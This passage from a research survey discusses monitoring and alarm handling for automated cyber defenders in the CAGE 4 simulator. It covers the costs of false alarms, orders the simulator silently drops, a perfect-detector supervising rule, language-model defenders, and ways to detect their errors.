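The direct attacker compromised few valuable machines, so every automated defender cost more than leaving the attack alone. Training with a small rate of false and missed alerts made the learned defender more cautious and cut its costs by 56% against the direct attacker and 40% against the exploring one. The human operators handled false alerts best, which gives some support to sending uncertain alarms to a person, but only five people took part, so their averages are rough. An intruder may also spread faster than a person can respond.

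Acting on alarms can lose points in CAGE 4 too. The team loses one point for each order to restore a machine, a penalty that the published reward tables omit. KEEP gives about 77 such orders per episode, which accounts for 41% of its losses against the standard attacker. If each of the five agents had a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5% per step and restored a machine after every alarm, the false alarms alone would lose the team about 125 points per episode, two thirds of KEEP's usual loss.

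An order also has no effect if the agent is still restoring a machine, which takes five steps. The simulator drops the order without an error message, but still deducts a point if it was an order to restore. KEEP and H-MARL check that an agent is free before giving it an order, but a separate monitor that sends its own orders could easily omit this check.

Rice and colleagues measured the effect with a supervising rule that acts as a perfect detector: it has access to the true state of every machine and orders agents to restore compromised machines. When the rule sent its orders immediately, only 60.5% took effect with KEEP and 35.8% with H-MARL, but about 99% took effect when it waited until the agent was free. Against Wrecker, waiting improved the average score by 173 points with KEEP and 316 with H-MARL.

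Even with perfect information, the rule helped little against the standard attacker. With waiting, it added 12.5 points to KEEP's average score and 3.3 to H-MARL's, gains small enough to be due to chance. Against Wrecker, it added about 625 points for KEEP and 415 for H-MARL. Acting on an alarm therefore seems worthwhile mainly when an attack is causing serious damage. This supports task-driven detection, although a real defender often lacks the information to estimate the damage.

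A less disruptive first response would make false alarms less harmful. Nyberg and colleagues set the penalty for isolating a machine from other subnets at half the penalty for shutting it down. Collecting more data about the machine would disrupt its users even less, but it would give a real attacker more time.

### Defenders built on language models

A language model can defend a network without first training in a simulator. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave several models a text description of each CAGE 4 observation and asked for an action and a reason. KEEP scored better than a team of only language-model agents and was about 104 times as fast. The researchers ran only two episodes per setting. They also used mostly small models, so larger and newer ones may do better.

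The main difficulty for OOD detection is that an operator usually doesn't know what data a language model was trained on, and so cannot measure how far an observation is from that data. Recordings from the operator's own network can show what is unusual on that network, but not what is outside the training data. The training data may cover an attack technique that has never been used on the network, or may contain nothing about an internal program that the staff use every day.

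A monitor could instead ask the model for several answers to the same observation and measure how much they differ, as FIPER does with robot plans. The extra requests would make an already slow defender slower, and the monitor would miss errors that the model repeats consistently. In early trials, for example, a model assumed that the action "Remove" disconnected a machine, when it deletes malicious processes. Castro and colleagues solved this by adding definitions to the prompt. Without them, a model could make the same mistake in every answer.

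A monitor can also check what happens to the model's orders, which requires no knowledge of the training data. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) reports that language-model attackers could succeed on a network with unfamiliar addresses but sometimes got stuck repeating invalid actions. Counting repeated or rejected orders would probably catch such loops.

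In CAGE 4, a monitor would also have to compare an agent's orders with the actions that took effect, because dropped orders cause no error. Castro and colleagues grouped 499 decisions by theme, all made by a language-model defender in one episode. Rice and colleagues point to one group of 101 decisions in which the agent ordered an analysis while it was still setting up a decoy, so the simulator would have dropped the order.
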